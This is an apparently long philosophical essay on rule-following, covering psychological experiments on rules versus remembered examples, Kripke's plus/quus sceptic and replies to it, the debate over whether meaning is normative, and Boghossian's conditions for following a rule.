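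Wright prefers to think of the speaker as we think of a homing pigeon. A theorist can write a program that would get a pigeon home from what it can sense, and a biologist can then ask whether real pigeons embody that program. Neither has to suppose that the pigeon knows the program or is trying to obey it. Wright admits that someone still needs to explain what it is to "embody" information, and does not claim to have done so himself. The blog post grants that Evans and Davies found good ways to choose between theories that agree about every sentence, but objects to saying that the speaker knows the chosen theory, because the speaker does not grasp what it states and could not offer it as a reason for anything.

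### Rules and remembered examples

Evans and Davies based their arguments on imaginary speakers. Psychologists have run experiments on a similar problem, but in their work the alternative to following a rule is usually remembering examples. For example, you may call an animal a dog because it barks and is furry, or because it reminds you of the dog next door.

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, distinguish applying a rule from judging by similarity by how the mind matches a new thing to what it has stored. When people apply a rule, they check a few general conditions, which the thing either meets or does not. Judging by similarity involves comparing the thing in all its detail with equally detailed memories, and the match can be better or worse. Both processes can use the same stored knowledge. For example, someone can apply "monkeys like bananas" as a rule when she meets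 a monkey, or use it as a basis for comparison to guess that a gorilla would like bananas too.

They then face an argument that the distinction is empty. Take any rule *R* and define the distance between two things as follows:

*D*(*x*, *y*) = 0 if *R*(*x*) = *R*(*y*), and *D*(*x*, *y*) = 1 otherwise.

Anyone who classifies things by their nearest neighbour, as measured by *D*, will reproduce the rule exactly. Hahn and Chater answer that *D* does not measure similarity in any ordinary sense. It does not allow degrees of similarity, and it treats a dachshund and a wolfhound as identical because both are dogs.

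A more realistic example is harder to settle. Suppose an imaginary animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots) and a "digger" otherwise. One person counts the features and checks whether there are at least two. Another pictures the ideal builder, which has all three, and says "builder" if the animal is close enough. A very simple artificial neural network could add up three signals and respond when the total reaches two. All three methods agree on all eight possible combinations of features. By Hahn and Chater's definitions, the first method uses a rule, the second uses similarity, and the network does neither. They add that methods with identical outputs may still differ in how easily a system learns them, how easily it changes them, and how it behaves under disturbance. Evans had appealed to much the same differences.

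In 1992 the psychologists Edward Smith, Christopher Langston and Richard Nisbett proposed eight criteria for deciding whether people reason with abstract rules. Someone is more likely to be using a rule if she:

1. does as well with unfamiliar material as with familiar material;
2. does as well with abstract material as with concrete material;
3. applies the rule to exceptions early in learning, like a child who says "goed";
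4. does worse as a problem calls for more rules;
5. does better on a problem that comes just after another problem with the same rule;
6. mentions the rule, or part of it, while thinking aloud;
7. gets better at particular problems after training in the rule in the abstract;
8. gains as much from practice in another subject as from practice in the same one, provided that the rule is the same.

They concluded that people do use several such rules in everyday problems. These include *modus ponens* (from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*", infer "*q*"), rules about permission and obligation, and the law of large numbers, by which a bigger sample is a better guide. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry on everyday problems, and found that training in psychology and medicine had large effects.

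Hahn and Chater reviewed several of the eight criteria, along with other tests, and found that most were weaker than they looked. Much of the evidence shows that people store information in an abstract form, but not that they store it as a rule. In one experiment by Langston and colleagues, people did better at checking whether a conditional sentence held after working on another of the same type, such as a permission, even though the wording was quite different. They might have been applying a rule about permissions. Or they may have stored each sentence with a label such as "permission" or "obligation", and then compared the new sentence with the stored ones that had the same label.

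A similar doubt affects experiments on made-up grammars. Subjects memorise strings of letters without knowing that rules generated them, and later judge which new strings are grammatical. They do better than chance even when the new strings use a different set of letters, though usually not by much. Computer models that only draw analogies between whole strings do as well as people or better, so this result may not favour rules, even though the new strings look nothing like the old ones.

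The strongest result Hahn and Chater report concerns extrapolation. People who have learned to hold down a button longer for larger shapes hold it longer still when they see a shape larger than any in training. If they were copying the nearest example, they would hold it only as long as they had for the largest training shape. This is good evidence against reliance on remembered examples, but it does not show that people follow a rule, because a simple network could do the same.

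Mistakes can be more informative than successes, as Evans saw. Hahn and Chater suggest teaching people the rule "not red, or a triangle" and waiting for them to forget it. A person who misremembers it as "red, or not a triangle" will wrongly accept every red square and wrongly reject every blue triangle. A person who relies on examples and misremembers one red square should misjudge only things that look like that square. Hahn and Chater knew of nobody who had tried this.

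In real cases of brain damage, some patients can still read words with regular spelling but can no longer read the exceptions, while others have lost the regular links between spelling and sound. Many researchers have taken this as evidence that readers have rules and a separate list of exceptions. Hahn and Chater accept that there may be two separate routes from print to sound, but computer models suggest that neither route has to contain rules. Wright made much the same objection, that sentences or words lost together have a common cause, which may or may not be a rule. Hahn and Chater conclude that no single test will decide between rules and similarity in general, although several tests that support the same answer may be persuasive.

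### People who have the rule in front of them

In all these cases the investigator has to guess what rule, if any, the subjects are using. In 1991 Scott Allen and Lee Brooks removed the guesswork by telling people the rule for sorting drawings into builders and diggers. According to *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006), subjects practised on eight drawings and then classified eight new ones, each identical to one of the old drawings except for its spots.

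One practice animal has six legs, a round body and no spots. It is a digger because it has only one of the three features. A new animal that is the same but with spots is a builder, though it looks very much like the digger the subjects remember. Another practice animal has two legs, a round body and spots. It is a digger, and so is a new animal that is the same but without spots. Anyone who only applied the rule should have found both new animals easy. But Allen and Brooks found that people were slower or less accurate, or both, when a new animal resembled an old one from the other category.

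Thibaut and Gelaes noticed that applying the rule could by itself produce this difference, so the difference does not prove that memory was interfering with the rule. Suppose a subject checks the features in the order the rule lists them: legs, then body, then spots. The spots can change the answer only if the legs and body point to different categories. So she has to check all three features of every misleading animal, but she can stop after two for every helpful one. Also, half of the helpful animals had all three features of their category, and none of the misleading ones did. She could therefore be slower and make more mistakes on the misleading animals even if she remembered none of the drawings.

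Thibaut and Gelaes repeated the experiment with 24 students, who kept the written rule in view throughout and practised on each of the eight animals five times. They moved spots to the middle of the rule and left the clearest animals out of the comparison, and the effect disappeared. It returned when they made the new animals resemble the old ones more closely, and also when they showed the parts of each animal separately. So old examples can interfere with a rule even when people have it in front of them, but the resemblance apparently has to be close.

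Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, separated the two influences better by letting resemblance depend only on features that the rule does not mention. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) describes the procedure. An object was an A if it had an upside-down triangle at the sides, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. Subjects learned this rule, saw 12 objects that obeyed it, three times each, and then judged 96 new objects, half of which obeyed it. Half of the new objects had the same body and antenna shapes as some of the examples, and the other half had shapes that none of the examples had. Someone who judged by resemblance alone would have been right half the time.

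The subjects made mistakes on only 5 to 9 per cent of the objects, so they were clearly using the rule. Yet when an object fitted the rule, they said so faster if it also resembled an example. This happened even when the experimenters told them after each answer whether they had been right. Hahn and colleagues suggest that people have no conscious control over the effect.

To see how such a result could arise, *Ignore Similarity If You Can* simulated a person who on each trial either applies the rule or searches memory for a matching example. When it used only the rule, the simulation made about two errors in a run, and resemblance made it 5 milliseconds faster. When it used only memory, it made 48 errors, and resemblance made it 199 milliseconds faster. Some mixtures of the two matched both the errors and the speed of the people who had received no feedback. With feedback, however, the simulation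 learned to avoid using memory, and the effect of resemblance shrank, which did not happen in real people.

These subjects met both of Quine's conditions for guidance, yet the rule alone did not produce their answers. An observer who saw only the answers would have thought the subjects were following a rule with occasional slips, and would have missed the second influence. Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy (2018) also found that in some conditions the same person used both rules and examples, and they found no consistent shift from one to the other with practice. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum argues that both are special cases of a single statistical way of generalising. If he is right, an experimenter who asks which of the two guided a subject may be assuming a distinction that does not exist in the subject's mind.

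### Instructions and payoffs

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner drew a different distinction, based on how a person came to behave as she does. He compared a baseball player running to catch a ball with a ship's commander trying to be under a satellite when it comes down. Their movements might look similar on a diagram. But success and failure in thousands of earlier catches have shaped the player's running, and he may be unable to explain how he does it, while the commander follows instructions that somebody has worked out. Skinner called the player's behaviour *contingency-shaped* and the commander's *rule-governed*. A contingency is a relation between what someone does and what happens as a result. By a rule, Skinner meant something in words, which puts him close to Quine.

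The two kinds of behaviour should start to differ when their consequences change. In 1981, Eliot Shimoff, Charles Catania and Byron Matthews tested this on students who pressed a key to earn points worth money. At first, only slow pressing earned points. The experimenters told some students to press slowly and trained others to the same rate with step-by-step rewards and no instructions. When they then dropped the requirement to press slowly, the students trained with rewards tended to speed up, while those who had received instructions tended to stay slow.

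Before the change, an observer might have been unable to tell the groups apart, so the experiment provides the kind of evidence Evans wanted. It also shows that the history of a person's behaviour can affect what they do next. However, people can be insensitive to such a change simply because they never press faster, and so never find out that doing so now earns extra points. To rule this out, an experimenter has to check that the instructed subjects sometimes pressed faster and collected the extra points.

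### Causing an answer and setting a standard

Almost all of this evidence concerns which mechanism produces the behaviour, and a pigeon could pass tests of this kind. The patient's loss of ten sentences together shows something about how her brain stores words, but not whether she regards any use of *a* as a mistake. The same is true of reading after a stroke, longer presses at larger shapes, and most of the eight criteria.

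The mechanism that produces a person's answer can also differ from the standard by which she judges it. Suppose that a subject calls a spotted animal a digger because it looks like one she remembers, then groans and says, "No, six legs and spots." Her answer came from memory, but she judged it by the rule. In their experiment, Allen and Brooks supplied the standard themselves by giving subjects the rule and counting departures from it as errors. The errors could therefore reveal a second mechanism, but not how much the subjects cared about the rule.

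Thinking aloud comes closest to providing evidence of the standard a person accepts, and it may be better for this purpose than its reputation suggests. Psychologists distrust it because people sometimes report rules that other evidence shows they did not follow. Such a report is wrong about what caused the answer, but it may still correctly describe how the person thinks she should have answered.

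Hampton argues in *Rules and similarity* that the notion of a rule explains very little unless we reserve it for explicit beliefs that people can share and that both control and justify what they do. This definition would end most of the disputes about mechanism, and it rightly requires a rule to justify behaviour as well as cause it. But it excludes too much, because the speaker who adds "it" to rescue a sentence has no explicit belief about the restriction she was about to break, yet she still treats the sentence as wrong.

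The students who kept pressing slowly when pressing faster would have earned them more may have thought they were supposed to press slowly, or the instruction may only have started a habit. We can't tell which from their earnings. It would help to see whether a student who pressed too quickly by accident, with no points at stake and nobody watching, slowed down again as if she had made a mistake or just carried on.

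## Kripke's problem: whether any fact fixes the rule

A student who slows down after pressing the key too fast seems to be holding herself to a rule. Her correction fits the rule "press slowly", but it fits "press slowly until the end of term, and then press fast" just as well. Most people would say that something about her, perhaps in her mind, makes "press slowly" the rule she is following. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke presents a sceptic who argues that nothing does. Kripke endorsed neither this argument nor the solution he went on to describe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, he was setting out Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".

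### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (There is always some number that a person has not yet reached, and 57 is just a convenient choice.) She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. The sceptic suggests that Jones has always used "+" for a different function, *quus*, which we can write as ⊕:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and *x* ⊕ *y* = 5 otherwise.

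If Jones wants to go on using "+" as she always has, says the sceptic, she should answer 5.

There are 57 whole numbers from 0 to 56, and so 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums that Jones could have done, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately. Suppose she has done them all and got them all right. Both rules fit every answer. An observer who wants to know which rule she follows can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising odds in the light of evidence:

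odds of plus against quus after the answers = odds before × (probability of the answers if she follows plus ÷ their probability if she follows quus)

If she is equally likely to make a mistake with either rule, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1. An observer who started out thinking plus a million times more likely than quus should still think so after 3,249 sums, so all his confidence in plus over quus comes from what he believed beforehand.

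One more question, "What is 68 + 57?", could change the odds between plus and quus. Suppose someone who follows plus answers 125 in 99 cases out of 100, while someone who follows quus gives that answer by mistake once in 1,000. An answer of 125 then multiplies the odds in favour of plus by 990. By this measure, Kripke's example is easier than Quine's equivalent grammars, which agree about every string, so no question about which strings are allowed could shift the odds between them.

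The sceptic can reply that there are other rivals, such as a function that agrees with plus only up to a thousand, or only up to a million. Each new answer eliminates some of these and leaves infinitely many. The sceptic also has a deeper reply. The observer starts from the hypotheses "Jones follows plus" and "Jones follows quus", and assumes that each makes certain answers likely. The sceptic asks what would make either hypothesis true. When Jones answers 125, she may be following plus correctly, or she may mean quus and have made a mistake, or she may have changed what she means by "+" since yesterday. The observer can count her answer in favour of plus only if he assumes that these cases differ.

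Kripke's sceptic asks only about past meaning, because she and Jones need a language to argue in. She accepts that "plus" now stands for addition, and asks what made it stand for addition before. If she is right that nothing did, then nothing makes it stand for addition now either, because whatever was missing then is still missing.

Jones might protest that she learned a general instruction, such as "put the two heaps together and count the result", rather than a list of examples. The sceptic replies that Jones has also used "count" only finitely many times. Perhaps she meant *quount*, which means to count as usual unless one of the heaps had 57 or more items, and then to say 5. Any instruction that explains "count" will contain words that can be reinterpreted in the same way. Jones might also picture two heaps merging, or have a special feeling whenever she adds, but neither settles what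 she should write for numbers she has never encountered.

### What Jones would have answered

The obvious reply is that Jones would have said 125 if anyone had asked her. This is a form of *dispositionalism*, which in its simple form holds that what a person means by a word consists in how she is disposed to use it. On this view, Jones means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer questions of the form "*x* + *y*" with the sum. Kripke makes three objections.

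The *finitude* objection is that some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can therefore define a new version of quus that agrees with plus for every pair of numbers Jones could manage and gives 5 for the rest, and Jones's dispositions fit both functions. Blackburn replied that a glass can be disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Jones might likewise have a disposition to add numbers she will never reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian answered that we can imagine the same glass on Alpha Centauri, but to imagine Jones adding the enormous numbers we may have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she is disposed to beat him with the brain she has.

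Jared Warren published a better reply in 2020, which *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo 2021) explains clearly. Suppose Jones adds so slowly that she would die before reaching the fourteenth column of a long sum. She is still disposed to add the 1 and the 3 in that column if she comes across them. She has a similar disposition for every column, and Warren says that together these make up a *composite disposition* to give the sum, which she can have without a bigger brain. The sceptic can still ask why the small steps should combine into addition, when they could equally be the start of a procedure that ends with "and now write 5". But Warren does seem to have shown that Jones has enough dispositions to cover sums she couldn't live to finish.

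The *error* objection concerns people who are disposed to get things wrong. Smith always forgets to carry, so when asked for 19 + 19 she writes 28. We want to say that she has made a mistake. But if she means by "+" whatever function her answers fit, then she means a function that leaves out carrying, and 28 is correct.

The *normativity* objection is that dispositions are the wrong kind of fact. If Jones meant addition and intends to stick to what she meant, she *should* answer 125, even if she is tired or careless and answers something else. A disposition concerns only what she would answer. Kripke thought this was the fundamental objection and that the others reduced to it.

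### Keeping the mistakes out

A dispositionalist might answer the error objection by counting only what Jones would say in ideal conditions, when she is sober and rested and has all the time she needs. Kripke replies that she would then give the sum only if she means addition. If she means quus, she would answer 5. So the dispositionalist has to assume what Jones means to predict what she would say.

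Guardo adds that it is hard to specify ideal conditions under which Jones would give the right answers. If we give her an enlarged brain, her answers no longer depend on the brain she actually has. Similarly, a diamond cup is not fragile just because it would break if someone first gave it the structure of ordinary glass. If we give her only a very long life and a supply of paper and pencils, she keeps any incorrigible tendency to make mistakes. Smith, for example, would still forget to carry.

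Checking does not always remove mistakes, so the dispositionalist cannot simply count the answer a person would settle on after checking. Jones might write 115 for 68 + 57, look again and change it to 125, but when Smith checks 19 + 19, she gets 28 again. The dispositionalist also cannot say that Jones's later answer counts because she *corrected* the earlier one, since that assumes which answer was right. He can say only that she changed it, and people sometimes change right answers to wrong ones.

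A related proposal is that a speaker's meaning is fixed by what she would say if she had all the relevant information. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, considers someone who calls a distant horse a "cow" because she has the wrong idea of what cows look like. She would take this back if she knew more. Berg objects that, if the speaker's dispositions had already made "cow" mean "cow or horse", she would have nothing to take back. Defenders can reply that her better-informed verdict fixed the meaning all along, but they must then say which information is relevant, and Berg suspects that this depends on what the word means.

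Warren's own account combines several of these ideas. He calls a situation *normal* if nothing interferes with the general working of Jones's mind. Her disposition to give an answer is *general* if she gives it in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind, and *stable* if the share of other answers tends to zero as she keeps trying the sum. On Warren's account, Jones means addition by "+" if and only if she has a general and stable disposition to give the sum in normal situations. Warren appeals to the conditions in which human minds evolved and developed to say what counts as interference without mentioning meaning. Oxygen affects how Jones thinks, but it does not count as interference because it was always part of those conditions.

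Berg argues that the test of stability allows rules that it should exclude. One such rule, *temporal quaddition*, requires Jones to answer 5 to 68 + 57 on prime-numbered attempts and 125 on all others. If Jones always answers 125, her answers conflict with this rule on 25 of the first 100 attempts, but on fewer than 8 per cent of the first million, and the share keeps falling towards zero. Her answers are therefore stable by the standard of temporal quaddition as well as by that of addition. Warren could exclude temporal quaddition by allowing no exceptions, but he allowed them because real people sometimes make mistakes.

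Warren's test also assumes that "+" has the same meaning in all of Jones's uses. Someone who usually uses "bank" for a financial institution may occasionally mean the bank of a river, so the most common use of a word does not always show what the speaker means on a given occasion. If "+" were ambiguous in the same way, an odd answer might be correct quaddition rather than a failed attempt at addition. Lane similarly argues in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* that dispositionalists rely on an unexplained notion of repeating the same type of sign.

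Berg's broader complaint starts from Warren's concession that he does "not claim that errors are impossible in normal situations." Warren wants to filter out as many errors as he can, whereas Berg thinks the task is to explain what makes an answer an error at all. Warren can explain an occasional slip, because it differs from what Jones nearly always says. He has more trouble with a speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches and calls them both "elm". She may know that they are different trees and that the word applies to only one of them, yet on Warren's account she means "elm or beech". If she instead means whatever other English speakers mean by "elm", the standard for her use of the word no longer lies in her own dispositions.

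Guardo grants for the sake of argument that the dispositions Warren appeals to match addition perfectly, but asks why those dispositions, rather than others, determine what Jones means by "+". Jones is also disposed to give wrong answers when drunk, and she has this disposition even while she is sober. Saying that the sober answers matter because they are right assumes that "+" means addition. Guardo argues that dispositionalists have no evidence for favouring some dispositions over others that is comparable to the brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage that scientists can cite for their view that the brain stores general knowledge in the neocortex.

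The best reply is in Ginsborg's (2010) review of *Oughts and Thoughts* by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who makes the same demand as Guardo. Kripke's sceptic asked for a fact that made it true that Jones meant addition, and the dispositionalist has named one, her disposition to add. Ginsborg sees no reason why the dispositionalist must also explain why this disposition made it true and not, say, her disposition to look both ways before crossing the road. The dispositionalist may call it a disposition *to add* because the sceptic has allowed everyone to use "plus" in its ordinary sense for now.

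This is a fair answer to someone who only wants a fact to be named, but it does less to explain why Jones's drunken answers are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) explains how the sceptic can respond. Suppose a dispositionalist finds a plausible principle that assigns addition as the meaning of "+" on the basis of what Jones is disposed to say. Another principle assigns quaddition on the basis of the same dispositions, and the dispositions do not determine which principle is correct.

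### Simpler rules

The observer who favoured plus by a million to one presumably did so because plus is simpler than quus. Kripke replies that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what Jones means only if there is a fact about what he means, which the sceptic denies.

In 1983, the American philosopher David Lewis argued that simplicity is part of what makes it true that Jones means addition, as well as evidence that she does. On his view, when several meanings fit the way someone uses a word, she means the most *natural* one, whose instances are most alike. If Jones adds large numbers, she is going on in the same way as before. Quadding them would be doing something different, and nothing in her amounts to an intention to do that. Lewis wrote that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", since its definition needs an "or otherwise". His view would also give a reason to prefer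 one principle for assigning meanings over another.

Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness applies both to physical properties, where Lewis needs it to explain laws of nature, and to mathematical functions. Kripke and Wright raise a different problem for appeals to simplicity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends it to Lewis. Jones knows straight away that 125 accords with what she means by "+", without reviewing her past sums and asking which function explains them most simply. This shows that Lewis has not explained how Jones knows what she means, but he may still be right about what her meaning consists in, just as people can know that they are thirsty without knowing what thirst is.

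Kripke also considers the idea that meaning addition is a basic state that can't be explained by dispositions or anything else. He calls this desperate, because it leaves the state completely mysterious. Boghossian is more sympathetic to the idea, at least for thoughts, and complains that Kripke never shows what is wrong with such a state. Other philosophers try to explain rule-following. Some appeal to an intention to conform to the rule, Ruth Millikan appeals to biological purposes that come from evolution, and Ginsborg appeals to a speaker's sense that her next step is appropriate.

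### Agreement in a community

Wittgenstein's solution, as Kripke reads him, is to concede that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition, and to explain instead when people are entitled to say that she does and why saying so is useful. They say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and when her mistakes look like failed attempts at the procedure they use themselves. If she answers 115 to "68 + 57", they will think she forgot to carry, but if she answers 5, they will begin to wonder whether she is adding at all. Such judgements are useful in practice because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as he does.

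Smith's neighbours can tell her that 28 is wrong, and so provide the standard that her own dispositions could not. But Kripke does not define the sum of two numbers as whatever most people would answer. That would be dispositionalism applied to a community, and it would face the same objections, because people will only ever do finitely many sums and whole communities make mistakes. In a case that Berg adapts from Boghossian, someone sees cows in a field on a dark, foggy night and calls them "horses". Even if everyone else would have said the same, "horse" would not mean "horse, or cow on a foggy night".

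A more serious objection to Kripke's solution is that it is incoherent. If there are no facts about meaning, then "Jones means addition" cannot state one and must serve another purpose, such as marking Jones as someone whose sums we can trust. But a sentence that serves another purpose can still be used correctly or incorrectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Glenn, who says, "Let's write a fugue!" His remark could follow a rule that makes it correct when he plans to write a fugue, or one that makes it correct when he plans to write a fugue before a certain date or a novel after it. If nothing about Glenn or his community determines which rule applies, his remark has no definite meaning. The same problem arises for "Jones means addition" and for any rule about when to say it. Critics such as Boghossian and Hattiangadi conclude that the solution relies on the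 kind of facts it denies.

George Wilson tries to avoid this result by arguing that the sceptic defeats only one picture of meaning, on which speakers first pick out a property and then attach a word to it, fixing the word's correct use for ever. On his view, there could still be facts about what Jones means if these are settled gradually as people go on using the word. Critics doubt that this stops the sceptic from asking which way of continuing to use the word settles what Jones means.

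### Whether meaning is normative

Kripke's normativity objection assumes that meaning something by a word has consequences for what one ought to do. Boghossian gave a short argument for this in 1989. If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word to a thing only if the thing is green, and so that is how a speaker ought to apply it. Nearly everyone accepts the first step. Hattiangadi rejects the second. According to Ginsborg, she distinguishes two principles, which for the word "green" come to this:

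- *Norm-Relativity*: if someone means green by "green", she applies it correctly to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
- *Normativity*: if someone means green by "green", she ought to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

Hattiangadi accepts Norm-Relativity, but says that "correctly" only describes whether a use of the word meets a standard. It does not oblige anyone to meet that standard, just as a height requirement for a fairground ride does not oblige any child to be tall. Normativity would require a speaker to apply "green" to every green thing, which nobody could do. Normativists can weaken the principle, for instance to say that speakers *may* apply the word only to green things. But Hattiangadi's main argument is that lying is sometimes permissible. If neither a speaker nor her audience cares whether she is telling the truth, she seems to break no obligation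 by calling a red thing "green".

A speaker who wants to tell the truth ought to call only green things "green", but Hattiangadi replies that almost any fact has similar consequences for what people ought to do. In a passage quoted in *The Normativity of Meaning*, she observes that people ought to carry umbrellas in the rain, but a theory of rain need not account for that.

Daniel Whiting, who defends normativity, answers that the liar still breaks the obligation to use words correctly, though the offence may be slight and other considerations can outweigh the obligation. Claudine Verheggen finds this unconvincing, because the liar chooses the word "green" for what it means. But she also thinks that meaning differs from rain, which matters only to people with certain desires. A word's meaning, she argues, always bears on what someone should say if she wants to say something meaningful. The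 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the rules for castling in chess, which bind anyone who wants to castle. It adds that this may not separate meaning from rain, since a speaker may not care whether what she says is correct.

*Normativity and correctness* gives a different reply, distinguishing using a term correctly from applying it truthfully. A man who thinks that "arcane" means *ancient* may call an old and obscure custom "arcane". His remark is true, but he has misused the word. Hattiangadi's principles concern only truth, so they do not cover his mistake. Her allies can answer that if he always uses the word this way, it means *ancient* when he says it. This answer is less convincing if he would be embarrassed to learn the dictionary definition, because that suggests he was trying to use the word as other people do.

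If Hattiangadi is right, dispositionalists do not have to derive an "ought" from a disposition, and what Kripke considered his fundamental objection fails. She still thinks the error objection defeats them, along with those who define meaning by a community's use. Ginsborg doubts that Hattiangadi can keep one objection without the other. She thinks the demand to separate good dispositions from bad ones makes sense only if a speaker's meaning is supposed to guide her, and Hattiangadi denies that it has to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two objections as independent, and Smith's case supports this. Even if Smith has no duty of any kind to give the sum, a theory that makes 28 the right answer to her question misdescribes what she means.

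Hattiangadi thinks that every theory of meaning so far has failed, but she rejects the sceptic's conclusion that nobody means anything by any word. If that were true, her own conclusion would be meaningless too. She therefore thinks it more reasonable to believe that there are facts about meaning and that philosophers have not yet worked out what they are.

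## Accepting a rule and acting on it

Suppose Hattiangadi is right, and some fact makes addition the rule Jones is following. Jones still has to get from the rule to the answer 125. In *Epistemic Rules*, Boghossian (2008) argues that this step is puzzling even if we can fully answer Kripke's sceptic. To show why, he first asks what following a rule involves beyond behaving as the rule requires.

Boghossian says behaviour *conforms* to a rule where Quine would say it fits. People can follow a rule without conforming to it. A woman whose rule is to answer every email at once may not notice one, or may write a reply and forget to send it. She can also conform to a rule without following it, since any behaviour conforms to many rules. If she answers an email at once on a rainy day, she conforms to "answer emails at once when it rains", but that need not be her rule.

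We can properly judge people by a rule even when they are not following any rule. Boghossian gives the example of Nora, who has a hunch at the roulette table that the next number will be 36 and bets all her money on it. We can criticise her belief as irrational because she has no good evidence for it. But she need not have been following any rule, since she may never have acted on a hunch before.

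Nora has not accepted any commitment that her bet could fulfil. According to *Rules, Meaning and Intention* (Boghossian, 2005), when a person follows a rule, her behaviour is right or wrong relative to a commitment she has accepted. A gambler may have accepted the rule "after a long run of reds, bet on black". It is a bad rule, because earlier spins don't affect the next one, but if he bets on black after ten reds, he has acted correctly by that rule.

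The commitment must also produce the behaviour in the right way. Suppose that a scientist accepts the email rule and programs a colleague's brain to make him answer every email at once, like a zombie. The rule is then part of the cause of the replies, but the colleague is not following it. Boghossian allows that the colleague's brain might be. The colleague himself would be following the rule only if his own acceptance of it were his reason for replying.

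### Four conditions, and a calculator

Boghossian sums this up in four conditions. Suppose that a person follows the rule "if C, do A", where C is a kind of situation and A a kind of action. Then:

- *Acceptance:* she has in some way accepted the rule.
- *Correctness:* relative to what she has accepted, she acts correctly if she does A when C holds, and incorrectly if she does not.
- *Explanation:* when she does A in following the rule, her acceptance of the rule explains why she does it.
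- *Rationalisation:* her acceptance of the rule also makes doing A rational from her point of view.

Kripke wrote that a rule "justifies" the answers of someone who follows it. Boghossian prefers "rationalises", because people follow bad rules too. The gambler's rule makes sense of his decision to stake his house on black without justifying it.

Unlike Quine's conditions, these do not require the person to be able to state the rule. They do require the rule to be her reason for acting, whereas Quine required it only to be a cause of her action.

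On Boghossian's account, a calculator meets the conditions of acceptance, correctness and explanation. It has "accepted" the rule for addition only in the sense that somebody programmed it to add, but that programming explains why it displays 125 for 68 + 57. It fails the condition of rationalisation, because a calculator does nothing for reasons. Boghossian therefore says that it follows the rule only in a *sub-personal* sense, as a part of someone's brain might. A rule is followed in the *personal* sense when the person herself follows it.

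Evans's imaginary speaker seems to be in the same position as the calculator. Her internal states explain how she understands a sentence, but they are not her reasons for anything.

A calculator probably does not meet the condition of correctness. If a faulty one displays 115, it seems to fall short of its makers' standard rather than one of its own, as does the traffic-light box that sticks at green.

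### Accepting a rule as intending to conform to it

The four conditions leave open what it means to accept a rule. A natural answer is that a person accepts a rule by intending to conform to it. The philosopher Philip Pettit includes this in his definition of rule-following, which requires that the person's conformity, or at least her attempt to conform, be intentional.

Wright proposed the same view as a reply to Kripke's sceptic. Intentions can be general, so a person's intention to give the sum of any two numbers covers 68 + 57 and every other sum, including those she would not live to finish. Boghossian (2012) explains in *Blind Rule-Following* that, for Wright, the real difficulty is how people know their own intentions so easily. A man doesn't have to run through the rules of chess in his head to say with authority that he wants to play. But if he turns out not to understand the rules,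 we will no longer accept what he said.

The intention view describes the email rule well. The woman adopts a policy on Monday, and on Thursday she answers a message at once because that is her policy. Applying the view to words takes more care. A speaker can mean *square* by "square" without intending to apply the word only to square things. A liar who calls a round table "square" has no such intention, but he still means *square*. Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, agrees with the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami that the relevant intention is to let others judge one's uses of the word by whether the thing is square. The liar has this intention, although his behaviour does not show it. A speaker could even misuse a word persistently and still mean by it what everyone else does.

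Another difficulty is that people seem to follow rules they cannot state, although they usually know what they intend. Boghossian's example is morality. Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to judge acts by their consequences, and also about whether people in fact do. If each of us intended to conform to certain moral rules, we would expect to know fairly precisely what those rules were. Grammar is an even clearer case, since linguists have spent years trying to state its rules.

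Defenders of the intention view can appeal to *tacit intentions*, which a person has without ever consciously spelling them out. Boghossian says nobody has yet explained this notion satisfactorily, but he does not think the task is clearly hopeless. An explanation would have to show why such a state is an intention and not just a cause of behaviour. Wright himself had doubted, in discussing Evans, that a speaker who has never thought about a rule could intend to conform to it.

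### The circle between intention and meaning

Many philosophers believe that people think in mental symbols, which together make up a *language of thought*. Boghossian reads Kripke as assuming that these symbols, like spoken words, get their meaning from rules for their use. If we add this assumption to the intention view, we go round in a circle:

1. To follow a rule, a person must already have an intention to conform to it.
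2. To have that intention, she must have mental symbols that mean something.
3. For her mental symbols to mean something, she must use them according to rules.
4. So, to follow any rule, she must already be following a rule.

Nobody could then follow a rule or have a thought. Appealing to tacit intentions does not avoid this conclusion, because a tacit intention must also be to do one thing and not another.

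Pettit avoids the circle by denying that thoughts get their content from rule-following. On his view, a creature that followed no rules could still have the beliefs, desires and intentions it needed to start following them. In 2005 Boghossian was inclined to keep the link between meaning and rules and give up the intention view. By 2008 he thought Pettit's solution was available. A woman can follow a rule for using the word "tiger" because her understanding of the word can be her reason for applying it to an animal. It makes little sense to say that she follows a rule for using a symbol in her brain, since she has no access to the symbol and doesn't know whether it exists.

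Reiland (2024) supports this in *Rule-Following II*. People normally speak intentionally, but having thoughts about the world cannot always be an intentional action, because nobody can act intentionally without already having such thoughts.

If rules do not give thoughts their content, something else must. Boghossian still favours treating that content as basic. This may be right, but it does not help an investigator find out what a particular thought is about.

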